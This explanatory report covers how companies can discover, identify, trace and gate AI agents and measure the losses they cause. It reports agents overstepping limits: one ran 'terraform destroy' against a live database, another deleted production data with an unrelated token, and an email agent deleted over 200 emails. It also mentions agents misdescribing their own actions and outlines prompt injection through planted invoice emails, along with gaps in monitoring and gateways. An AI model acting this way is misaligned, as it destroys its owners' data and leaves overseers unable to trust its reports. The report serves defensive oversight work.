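# Runtime visibility into AI agents and the measurement of enterprise risk

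## What an agent does at run time and what a company needs to see

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. Companies run agents that write code, answer customers, handle invoices and manage servers, often with nobody checking each step. Runtime visibility means being able to see what those agents do, as they do it and afterwards. Measuring the risk means using those observations to estimate how often the agents will cause a loss and how large the losses will be. Few companies seem ready to do either. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to be using agents at least moderately within two years, while only 21% reported a mature governance model for them.

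### The agent loop

An agent runs in a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's task, standing instructions, a list of tools and some facts about the environment. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that other software do something, such as query a database or send a payment. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This continues until the model returns an answer with no tool call, and one instruction can set off hundreds of calls. A session is one such run, from the first instruction to the last action.

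A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay suppliers. The agent reads invoice emails, looks up each supplier in a database, asks another company's agent to verify the bank details, and calls a payment service. An engineer reading the code would find the loop, the list of tools and some instructions, which may well include verifying the details before paying. But nothing in the loop enforces that order. Whether the agent verifies the details, or skips the check because an email claims someone already did it, depends on what the model produces from the text in the prompt at that moment.

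Most of that text does not exist until run time. Bolin points out that the servers supplying an agent's tools can change the list of tools mid-session, and that Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it gets too long. Instructions can be lost in the shortening. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists the case of an email assistant whose owner had told it only to suggest deletions. The instruction was lost when the program shortened its context, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

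The same study has the best evidence that an agent's surroundings matter as much as its program. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline. Nearly all had a matching copy that lacked only the hazard blamed for the harm, such as a test suite that shares its database with the live site. Agents built on five models from four vendors caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard in place and in at most 1% without it, although the agent's code was the same in both. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, still caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilt cases it could run.

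The same agent can also act differently each time it attempts the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times on each task, with the setting that controls random word choice at zero wherever the vendor allowed it. It scored each task for consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Scores were low for every model. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order, which is a problem when an agent must verify something before it pays. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces this sort of variation to randomness during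 execution, ambiguity in the task and shifts in the agent's approach. Clearer instructions help with the ambiguity. Testing before release is still worth doing, but it only measures the failure rate under test conditions, so the company also has to monitor real sessions to see how the agent behaves in use.

### What there is to record

The supplier-payments agent reaches its database and the payment service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard agents use to call tools. It reaches the other company's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to find each other and exchange tasks and results. Both kinds of traffic can produce telemetry, the data a running system emits about its own activity. Engineers usually organize telemetry into traces and spans, and the open standard OpenTelemetry provides a common format for them. A trace is the linked record of one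 piece of work, here the processing of one invoice from email to payment. A span is one timed step in a trace, such as the database query.

The company can also record from outside the agent, at a gateway. This server sits between agents and the models or tools they call, and can record or block each call. Security staff will want the records in their SIEM (security information and event management) system, where they collect and search events from the whole company. There they can compare an unusual payment with other events, such as an unusual login an hour earlier.

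Conventional telemetry is good at catching software that crashes or slows down, but agents often fail without doing either. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles expense claims. It reads the receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the reimbursement, and every span is recorded as successful, but the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. In another example, a patient wants to keep an appointment until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels it first and then finds no new slot, though again every call succeeds. To catch either failure, the company needs content capture, which means recording the text of prompts, tool arguments and responses as well as names, times and sizes. It also needs a person or program that can determine what the right answer would have been.

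### An agent deletes a production database

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) is a first-hand account of how ordinary such a failure can look to the person involved. Grigorev was moving a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev had ignored the agent's advice and put the new site into the same setup as DataTalks.Club, a live course platform with two and a half years of students' work on it.

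On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev started the job on a new computer and forgot that the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the account as empty and began to build everything again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources, stopped the run, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the old Terraform folder to the new computer for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletions its current way and would run "terraform destroy" instead, since Terraform had created the resources. He thought that sounded logical and let it go ahead.

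The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the automated backups. AWS staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his console and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. He says the incident was his own fault.

The destroy command was valid, the agent had permission to run it, and it completed without an error. It was a disaster because one file had been swapped for another some time before. People seem to miss this sort of thing often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call does to a filesystem.

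The case also helps to separate four things a company might want from its records. *Observability* is whether the company can see what happened. Grigorev more or less could, once he went back and worked out where the state file had come from. *Monitoring* is whether the company can tell that something is wrong now. Grigorev's only monitoring was watching the screen himself, and he learned of the deletion when the course site went down.

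Timing matters a great deal when an action is hard to undo. Wang, Pei and colleagues planted faults in 72 of 96 simulated workflows and compared ways of dealing with them. Repairing workflows after they had ended raised the share with a correct final result from 25% to 99%, but the share free of unsafe operations stayed at 50% because those operations had already happened. Interrupting the agent mid-run raised the share free of unsafe operations to 87.5%. Their detector caught every planted fault, but companies should not expect the same detection rate for faults that arise in real use.

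*Auditability* is whether the company can later prove to a bank, an insurer or a court what happened. For example, AWS could point to the request that told it to delete everything. An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than such a record. Wang, Alam and colleagues judged harm from the final state of files and accounts and ignored the agents' reports, because agents in several of the real incidents had misdescribed their own actions.

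*Risk measurement* means estimating how much a company might lose through what its agents do. A company can learn very little about that from one incident. Grigorev had a day's outage and took on a support contract that added about 10% to his bill, but he would have lost the older courses for good if AWS had not found the snapshot.

### How agents cause losses

Grigorev's agent did the job he had given it, but mistakenly did it to the wrong infrastructure. A payments agent can also make mistakes, such as misreading an amount or paying the same invoice twice. In the simulated customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models.

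Agents also act beyond their authority. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, his company, which makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent doing a routine job in the test environment encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production data. Crane says he had created the token to manage web domains and had no idea that it could delete anything. Abdelwahab of Railway, the hosting company, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the system honoured the request just as it would have honoured one from a deployment script. Railway later recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour window for reversing such deletions.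 A log of authenticated requests at Railway's end would not show that the agent lacked the authority to make a deletion that the token permitted.

A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. The supplier-payments agent is badly exposed to this because anyone can send an email with a fake invoice attached and a line telling the agent which account to pay.

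Failures can also pass from one agent to another. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a refund process in which one agent checks the policy and another issues the refund. The policy agent returns its answer under slightly different field names, and the payment system rejects the refund. The error appears in the second agent's log, although the first agent caused it. A wrong answer in the correct format may not trigger an error at all. If another company's agent relies on an out-of-date record and tells the payments agent that a bank account is verified, the money goes out. Finding the source of the error then means following the delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents who passed on the authority for the payment.

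It is hard to say how much each of these matters. Wang, Alam and colleagues sorted 199 incidents by cause, and the most common, with 82, was untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection. Most of those 82 were researchers' demonstrations, however. Of the 72 incidents that did real harm, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injection. Attacks make up a larger share in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), where 92 of the 184 records with real harm were attacks in the wild and 87 were failures with no adversary. Part of the difference is probably scope, as the registry includes events in which the AI system was the target or a person acted on its output, while Wang, Alam and colleagues kept only harm from an action that the agent chose. People may also notice some harms more than others, since a missing database comes to light within minutes but a leaked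 customer list might never do so. The figure of 2 is therefore not a good reason to stop worrying about prompt injection, particularly for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ran without incident. A company can know this about its own agents. Suppose the supplier-payments agent runs 10,000 sessions a month and 10 go wrong, a failure rate of one in a thousand. A manager who read 100 random sessions would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding at least one bad one.

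To do better than that, the company has to complete several steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. It has to find the agent, which may not be easy if a department set it up without telling anyone. It has to record what the agent did, link those records to the ones held by the payment service and the other company, and store them so that nobody can change them undetected. It can then try to detect the ten bad sessions and respond while the bank can still recall the money. With the resulting counts, it can estimate what the agent is likely to cost in a year and decide which payments a person should review, which ones the agent should be unable to make, and how much of the remaining loss to insure.

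## Finding the agents and assigning each an identity and an owner

The supplier-payments agent is easy to find if the company's engineers built it as an official project. But someone in accounting could also have built it in an afternoon, using an automation tool the company already pays for, their own login and a model account charged to a credit card. It would pay the same suppliers, and the security team would not know it existed.

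Unknown agents seem to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they did not know about, and 41% had done so more than once, yet 68% reported high confidence in their visibility. The press release's headline is that these companies "have" unknown agents, but respondents reported finding agents, which were then no longer unknown. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) also gives a fuller wording, "AI agent or workflow", which might include a good deal of ordinary automation. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

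Other surveys point the same way and have the same weakness. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a survey of 445 people for the security vendor Zenity. In it, 54% reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, though people can only report the ones they know about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also asked 285 people about agent registries in autumn 2025, for the identity vendor Strata. Only 21% kept a registry in real time, and another 32% relied on records that were not real-time. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers the most recent survey, which Enterprise Management Associates ran for Cequence Security. Of its 202 respondents, 47% lacked a reliable inventory. Most large companies plausibly have some agents they don't know about, but the exact percentages are less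 reliable, and none of them gives the share of a company's agents that is missing from its list.

### Where to look

The obvious place to start is the identity provider, the system that handles logins, such as Microsoft Entra or Okta. It lists accounts, sign-ins and the permissions staff have given to outside applications. An agent with its own account will appear there. An agent using a person's login will look like that person, and one using an API key (a secret string that a service accepts in place of a login) may bypass the identity provider entirely. This is a big gap, since 44% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Strata used or planned to use fixed API keys for agents.

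Cloud and model-provider accounts are the next source. The company can list the models and agents running in its accounts, and the bills show which departments are paying for model use. It cannot see inside accounts it does not own, such as the one paid for by credit card. A list of models also does not identify every agent, because ten agents may share one model.

Gateway logs give good detail on every call that passes through the gateway, but they miss any call that bypasses it, such as when a developer writes the model provider's address directly into the code. Ordinary network logs can fill some of the gap by showing which computers contacted a model provider, but it is hard to tell from those logs alone whether the contact came from an agent or from an employee using a chatbot in a browser.

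Companies can find agents by scanning staff computers for agent programs. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* (2026) lists 24 products that discover or control agents. One of them, Deckard, is a free scanner that the company Arthur announced in November 2026. It checks computers for programs that match signatures, which are descriptions of known agents, and also searches network logs, the SIEM and cloud AI platforms. Signature matching misses home-made agents, and scans do not reach employees' personal laptops.

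The last source is telemetry that engineers already collect for debugging. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that regularly fetches trace metadata from two observability services, LangSmith and Datadog. The program compares the system named in each trace with the company's registry. If there is no match, it creates an entry with the status "pending review" and prompts an administrator to assign an owner and a risk tier. It also saves a record of every scan, including those that find nothing, so the company can show an auditor that it ran the scans.

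Discovering agents from telemetry is sensible and takes little effort, but the evidence for it is thin. Bandara and colleagues report one run on one workspace in April 2026, which found a single unregistered system, a custom classification model in production with no owner. They found it by listing the four active models in the workspace's Amazon Bedrock account, not from traces. They give no figure for how many agents the method misses. A developer who never told anyone about an agent may well not have set up tracing for it either, so the paper is wrong to claim that discovery from telemetry eliminates the category of unknown AI systems.

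### Agents that are hard to find

Most of these sources can miss agents that staff install on their own computers. Microsoft notes that such agents can read files, run code and act for the user without touching managed cloud services, so the cloud accounts may hold no record of them. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that its security and device-management products would look for these agents on Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw and later adding coding agents such as Claude Code. The Defender part left preview in late October, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026), so companies that relied on Microsoft's tools had no finished product for finding these agents until a few weeks ago.

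Agents inside purchased software are harder to find. A vendor can add an agent to an expense system the company has used for years, and the company may notice only a new button. Nobody installs anything, and the traffic does not pass through the company's gateway because the agent runs on the vendor's servers. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ofer Klein, chief executive of the security vendor Reco, as warning that such agents work through existing permissions and OAuth grants. An OAuth grant is a standing permission for one application to act in another, for example to read a user's mailbox.

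The list of grants is often the best evidence the company holds. It shows that the expense system could read the mailbox, but not whether a person or an agent made it do so. The vendor keeps the prompts and tool calls unless it chooses to export them. A company has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can ask whether the product contains agents, whether customers can turn them off and which records customers get.

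An agent with a large job may start sub-agents to do parts of it, and each may exist for only a minute or two. An hourly scan of running agents has a one-in-thirty chance of catching a sub-agent that runs for two minutes, and even a perfect scan would produce an unusable list. It makes more sense to register the parent agent, note which tools and permissions it may pass on, and rely on traces to record the individual sub-agents.

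### What an inventory entry should hold

Finding an agent does not help much if nobody can tell what it is for. An entry for the supplier-payments agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, by name |
| Purpose | Pay valid supplier invoices |
| Model | Provider, model and exact version |
| Tools | Invoice mailbox, supplier database, the other company's verification agent, payment service |
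| Permissions | Read the mailbox and database; create payments up to a limit |
| Data reached | Suppliers' bank details, invoices and whatever else arrives in the mailbox |
| Identity | The agent's own account |
| Next review | A date, after which access lapses unless the owner renews it |

The exact version matters because a provider can change the model behind some names without the company changing anything. Bandara and colleagues flagged a system that called one such name, "gpt-4o-latest". Their registry records the model, owner, risk tier and how the system was discovered, but has no field for tools or permissions. The mapping that Microsoft planned for Defender comes closer to covering these, because it links each local agent to its device, its MCP servers, the identities it uses and the cloud resources those identities can reach.

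The inventory should take permissions from the system that enforces them, not from the owner's memory. An inventory based on what Crane believed about the PocketOS token would have omitted the token's ability to delete data.

Companies probably fill in the owner field worst. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Zenity, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The owner has to be someone who can tell whether a strange payment was intended and has the authority to turn the agent off. Listing "the finance team" is not enough, because everyone on the team can assume that somebody else is watching.

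Owners also change jobs, and projects end. About 30% of the agent pilots in the survey that Mascellino reports had been paused indefinitely or cancelled, and many still had credentials and access to live systems. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security had a formal process for retiring agents. The table includes a review date for these reasons.

### Why a borrowed login hides an agent

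When a program signs in to the payment service, the service uses its credential to identify an account, then logs the account, the time and the action. If the supplier-payments agent uses a clerk's login, the log records its payments just as it would record the clerk's own. Twenty payments in a minute would suggest a program, but a single payment would not. Because the company does not know which sessions were the agent's, it cannot count the agent's errors, and the clerk cannot prove that the agent made them.

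Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, paid for by the identity vendor Aembit. Agents used shared service accounts at 43% of their organisations and human identities at 31%, and 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. The results were more favourable in the survey in Mascellino, where 54.5% required and enforced a unique identity for every agent and only 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since the first survey's was about which kinds of identity were in use anywhere in the company, while the second's seems to have been about company policy.

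Borrowed logins also make it harder to stop an agent. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Aembit, the most common way to contain an agent, used by 49% of respondents, was to disable its identity or revoke its tokens. If an invoice-processing agent uses a clerk's login, this locks out the clerk too. The agent also gets all the clerk's permissions, including those unrelated to invoices.

An agent can act for a person while signing in with its own identity, and the log records both the agent and the person who delegated the task. This gets more complicated when the agent passes the task to another agent, because the company then has to follow a chain of delegation.

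### Registries and identities from the large platforms

A big company may have sales staff building agents in Salesforce, analysts building them in Databricks and developers building them in Amazon Bedrock, and each platform has its own console and list of agents. Microsoft's answer is Agent 365, a registry that went on general sale in May 2026 at $15 per user per month. Microsoft says it also combines the company's own agent lists, which were previously spread over several portals.

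According to Microsoft, agents that developers publish from Foundry, its platform for building agents, appear in the registry automatically. For outside platforms, an administrator sets up a connection and Agent 365 copies the platform's list of agents into the registry. Microsoft's guide to an early preview covered four platforms, and the administrator had to start each copy manually, so the registry did not show changes made since the last copy.

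Each managed agent also gets an Entra Agent ID, which *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes as a directory identity with owners, sign-in logs and risk scoring. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents from connected platforms, including Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and SAP, would get one too. Microsoft expects to finish the rollout in December. A company can then use the same system it uses for employees to apply access rules to an outside agent or revoke its access. The feature is still in preview, and what it can do varies by platform. Temporary privileged access for agents, which Microsoft (2026) announced the same day, is also in preview. It means that an agent doesn't have to hold powerful permissions all the time.

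Customers have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, by Microsoft's count, but that figure doesn't show how many agents remain unregistered. Scalzi lists the agents that Defender can monitor: those from three Microsoft tools, those built with the Agent 365 developer kit, and local agents on devices. An agent that someone wrote in plain code and runs on a rented server with an API key would probably not appear anywhere.

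### Estimating how many agents are still missing

A company can estimate how many agents it has by checking how many appear in both of two discovery sources. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a scan of staff computers finds 60 local agents, network logs reveal 45, and 30 are in both lists. The scan has therefore found 30 of the 45 agents in the logs, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all local agents, the 60 it found imply a total of 90. In general,

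N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each source found and m is the number that both found. Together the two sources found 60 + 45 − 30 = 75 different agents, so about 15 are missing and coverage is 75/90, or 83%.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 89.5, with a 95% interval from about 77 to 102, so the company might be missing between about 2 and 27 agents.

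The larger worry is that the formula assumes the sources are independent, meaning that an agent in one is no more or less likely to be in the other. If another 40 agents ran on personal laptops that neither the scan nor the logs could reach, the formula would still give 90, but the true total would be 130 and coverage only 58%. Pairing sources that look in different places can instead produce an overestimate. If the company compared 60 agents on staff computers with 45 in its cloud accounts and found 2 in common, the formula would give an absurd total of 1,350. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If the company failed to recognise 10 of the 30 shared agents as the same, because the scan listed them by computer and the logs by network address, the estimate would rise from 90 to 135.

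A random sample avoids much of this. The company could pick 100 employees at random and have someone go through every agent they use, on any device. If that turns up 20 agents and the scan had already found 12 of them, the scan's coverage is about 60%, though with so few agents it could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. It would help to promise beforehand that nobody will get into trouble for what they show.

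## Recording an agent's steps from inside the application and at gateways

Now that the supplier-payments agent has an entry in the inventory, the company can start recording what it does. Engineers can add code to the agent's program that reports each step (instrumentation), or send the agent's calls through a gateway and record them there. Instrumentation gives more detail, but a gateway is harder for an agent or a hurried developer to bypass. An agent that can move money probably warrants both.

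### The trace of one payment

Records are easier to search if every program uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes a set of names for generative AI, called semantic conventions. A working group has been developing them since April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). An `invoke_agent` span covers one run of an agent, a `chat` span covers one call to the model, and an `execute_tool` span covers one use of a tool. Each span has an ID for the whole trace, an ID of its own and the ID of the span that started it. Viewing software uses these IDs to arrange the spans in a tree.

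A supplier-payments session that goes well might look like this:

```
invoke_agent supplier-payments      INTERNAL  12.9 s
├── chat (model)                    CLIENT     1.4 s   2,000 tokens in
├── execute_tool read_invoice       INTERNAL   0.3 s
├── chat (model)                    CLIENT     1.9 s   5,000 tokens in
├── tools/call find_supplier        CLIENT     0.2 s
│   └── tools/call find_supplier    SERVER     0.1 s
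├── chat (model)                    CLIENT     1.5 s   5,500 tokens in
├── invoke_agent bank-verifier      CLIENT     4.1 s
├── chat (model)                    CLIENT     1.6 s   6,000 tokens in
├── tools/call create_payment       CLIENT     0.6 s
│   └── tools/call create_payment   SERVER     0.5 s
└── chat (model)                    CLIENT     1.2 s   6,500 tokens in
```

CLIENT marks a request to another program, SERVER marks that program's record of the request, and INTERNAL marks a step inside the agent's program. Tokens are the word fragments that model providers use to measure text. The `tools/call` spans follow separate conventions for MCP.

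An investigator can see from this tree, without reading the invoice, that the agent asked the other company to verify the bank details before it paid. If the agent had skipped that step, the second `invoke_agent` span would be missing, and if it had paid twice, there would be a second pair of `create_payment` spans.

The fields on each span contain more information. Most of the fields below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

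| Field | What an investigator can ask |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Which agent was this, and did the failures begin with a new release? |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Which spans belong to the same session, even if the agent restarted? |
| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Which model did the program request, and which exact version answered? |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | How much text did the model read and write at this step? |
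| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Did the model finish, stop to call a tool, or run out of room? |
| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Which tool ran, and which request from the model set it off? |
| `error.type` | Which step failed, and was it a timeout or something else? |
| `mcp.method.name`, `mcp.session.id` | Which entry in the tool server's own log matches this call? |

The two model fields deal with a problem from the inventory, where a provider can change the model behind a name. If the program requests "gpt-4o" and the answer comes from a dated version, the second field shows the date that version changed.

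Token counts can help detect unexpected input and shortened context. In the example, the count rises by 3,000 after the agent reads the invoice. If it rose by 30,000, the file might well contain more than an invoice. A drop from one `chat` span to the next suggests that the program has shortened the context, which is how the email assistant in the first section lost its instruction.

*Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) points out that OpenAI's count of prompt tokens includes text cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's count of input tokens excludes it. Under the conventions, the recorded figure should be the total. An engineer who copies Anthropic's figure unchanged will see a drop whenever the cache is in use, and could easily mistake it for a shortened context.

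For a payments agent, the conversation ID may be the most valuable field. AmtocSoft's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) describes a customer who found two $1,840 charges on an invoice. An agent had stalled, restarted from a saved state and called the payment tool again. The company had logged both calls, but nothing connected them to the same conversation. OpenTelemetry requires the ID only when it is available, so engineers whose program manages its own conversation history have to add the ID themselves.

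### Calls to MCP tools

Before the conventions covered MCP, an agent's program and the tool server typically produced separate traces with no link between them. The agent's side can link them by putting the trace ID and its own span ID in a request field called `params._meta`, as the Go package documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) does. The server then records its span as a child of the agent's span.

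This matters most when a payment request times out. The CLIENT span records an error, and the agent may well try again. If the SERVER span beneath it completed normally, the first payment went through and the second attempt paid the supplier twice. Without the SERVER span, somebody has to check with the payment service whether the first payment went through. An outside service may not share its spans, even if the company sends it a trace ID. The investigator also can't count on having a session ID to match against the service's log. The documentation for Koog, a framework for building agents, lists only the method name as required and the session ID as recommended (Koog's *Mcp*).

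General agent instrumentation and MCP instrumentation can also each create a span for the same tool call, so that one payment is counted twice. According to Greptime, under the conventions, MCP instrumentation should add its fields to the existing span instead. A company that counts payments from its traces should compare its count with the payment service's total to check that this works.

Monitoring software can also record a failed tool call as a success. A tool that fails may return an ordinary, successful response containing the flag `isError: true`, and software that checks only whether the request completed will miss it. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, lists such failures among the problems that the underlying message protocol never reports. The company can test its monitoring by sending a payment that it knows the service will reject.

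### Why the text is missing by default

None of these fields contains the text of prompts, answers, tool arguments or tool results, which is recorded only if the user opts in. OpenTelemetry cites storage cost, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data. Holloran adds that a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

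The default of omitting tool arguments is sensible for most software, but for a payments agent it leaves out the most important facts, the amount and the account number. If a planted instruction in an email caused the agent to ignore the verifier's result and pay a stranger, the trace could still contain the same twelve successful spans in the same order.

A company that wants the text can put it directly on the spans, where anyone with access to the traces can read it. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable for testing, or for production where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules. Otherwise it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and recording only a reference on the span. Greptime reports that most teams do this in production. A separate store also makes it easier to delete personal data on time, which privacy law may require.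 In spring 2026, OpenTelemetry still planned to create a standard way of writing those references but had not done so, so companies have had to invent their own.

As a low-effort compromise, engineers could add two custom fields to each `create_payment` span: the amount and a keyed hash of the account number, which is a code that only someone with the secret key can compute from the number. An investigator with the key could compute the code for the account in the supplier database and check whether the two match, while the trace would hold no account numbers. Investigators could also compare hashes of the tool list to see whether a server had changed the agent's tools mid-session, without storing the full definitions each time. They would still need the text to explain why the agent acted as it did and to detect many kinds of harmful behaviour.

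Anyone who turns on content capture should run a test session to check that the text arrives, because sources differ on the setting's name and a program may ignore a name it does not recognise. Holloran gives the name as `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, while Greptime ends it in `CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`.

### Whether the conventions are stable

In spring 2026 OpenTelemetry marked its pages on model spans and agent spans, along with the overview, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, as "Development", which means that the names may still change. The project then moved the conventions to a separate repository and left a notice, *Moved*, at the old address. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Holloran said on 4 December that everything in it was still marked Development.

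AmtocSoft says the fields beginning with `gen_ai` have been stable since late 2025, but this conflicts with the project's own pages from months later and is almost certainly wrong. The mistake may come from the few general fields in the same tables that are stable, such as `error.type`. It is also a reason to treat AmtocSoft's story about the double charge with some caution.

A company can end up with two sets of field names. Greptime notes that version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Existing instrumentation keeps using the older names unless someone switches it over, so a search for one name can silently miss agents that use the other. Many companies run a collector, a program that receives telemetry from applications and passes it on to storage. The collector can also translate old names into new ones and remove sensitive text, and Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry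 Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) covers both steps. If a company does this and its engineers keep each instrumentation library at a set version, the conventions seem worth using now, because the alternative is a private format that no other product can read.

### How a gateway works

To use a gateway, engineers point the agent's program at the gateway's address instead of the model provider's. For tools, the agent connects to the gateway as though it were the MCP server. The gateway identifies the agent from its credential, checks the request against a set of rules, adds the real key for the provider or payment service and forwards the request. The response returns through the gateway. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so it can log the full text in both directions. It is also an attractive target for attackers because it holds the keys and handles all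 the prompts in plain text.

A tool gateway can block payments precisely. A `create_payment` call arrives with the amount and account number as structured data, so a rule can refuse any payment over the limit or to an account not in the supplier database. The rule is ordinary code, so it works the same way whatever text led the agent to make the call. It does not catch a payment to the right supplier for the wrong invoice.

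A model gateway can refuse unapproved models, cap spending and strip bank details out of prompts. It can record that the model requested a payment, but not whether the agent's program carried it out. A tool gateway can record the payment, but not the email that led to it. A company that uses both should log the trace ID and conversation ID at each so that it can match their records of the same session.

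Gateways can also make the agent's own records less accurate. If a gateway sends a request to a different provider's model, the instrumentation in the agent's program may still record the expected provider. According to OpenTelemetry, `gen_ai.provider.name` may differ from the actual provider, which the response model and server address may help identify. The gateway's log should show which provider received the request.

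The delay a gateway adds depends almost entirely on what it checks. In the example trace, eight calls could go through a gateway: five to the model, two to MCP tools and one to the verifier. If simple rules add 10 milliseconds to each call, the session takes 80 milliseconds longer, which is under 1% of its 12.9 seconds. If a second model reads every call and takes half a second each time, the session takes 4 seconds longer, or nearly a third. Running the slow check only on the payment would be more sensible. These timings are invented, and a company should measure its own.

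The company also has to decide whether the agent should stop working when the gateway breaks down or send its calls around the gateway unrecorded. Stopping seems right for payments, because most suppliers can wait an hour for their money.

Many calls never reach a gateway. In the example, `read_invoice` is a function inside the agent's program, so the gateway has no record of it. The gateway also doesn't record the files a coding agent edits or the commands it runs, but the company can record these from the operating system. A gateway also misses agents inside purchased software. If it received only the traffic an agent was set to send through it, it would have missed the call that deleted PocketOS's data, which went straight to the hosting company. The company can close some of these gaps by keeping the real credentials only in the gateway and having its firewall block direct connections.

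Model providers can also record some of an agent's steps. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic launched a public beta in October that exports traces from its platform to a customer's observability tools. This should save work for companies that use Anthropic's models, but a provider can only record what reaches it. If a tool runs on the company's own servers, the provider would presumably record only the model's request to use it and, later, the result in the next prompt.

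### Comparing the methods

Instrumentation can be automatic, meaning that a library adds the recording code to software it already knows, or engineers can write it by hand.

| Method | Coverage | Effort | Reliance on the agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentation by hand | Any step the engineers think to record | High for each agent, and again whenever the agent changes | Complete |
| Automatic instrumentation | Calls made through libraries and frameworks it supports | Low where support exists | Usually complete |
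| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, with their text, but nothing inside the program | One large setup, then new addresses and credentials for each agent | Low if credentials and a firewall force calls through it |

Automatic instrumentation is the obvious place to start. Greptime shows a single line of Python that sets it up for OpenAI's client library. Duggan (2026), in *OTel Isn't Going Well (And I Made A Spreadsheet About It)*, calls it "genuinely magical" but describes a steep jump in difficulty when something has to be instrumented by hand, and notes that some programming languages lag years behind others. The supplier-payments agent would probably meet this problem at `read_invoice`, because the company wrote that function itself and no library instruments it automatically. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument such tools by hand.

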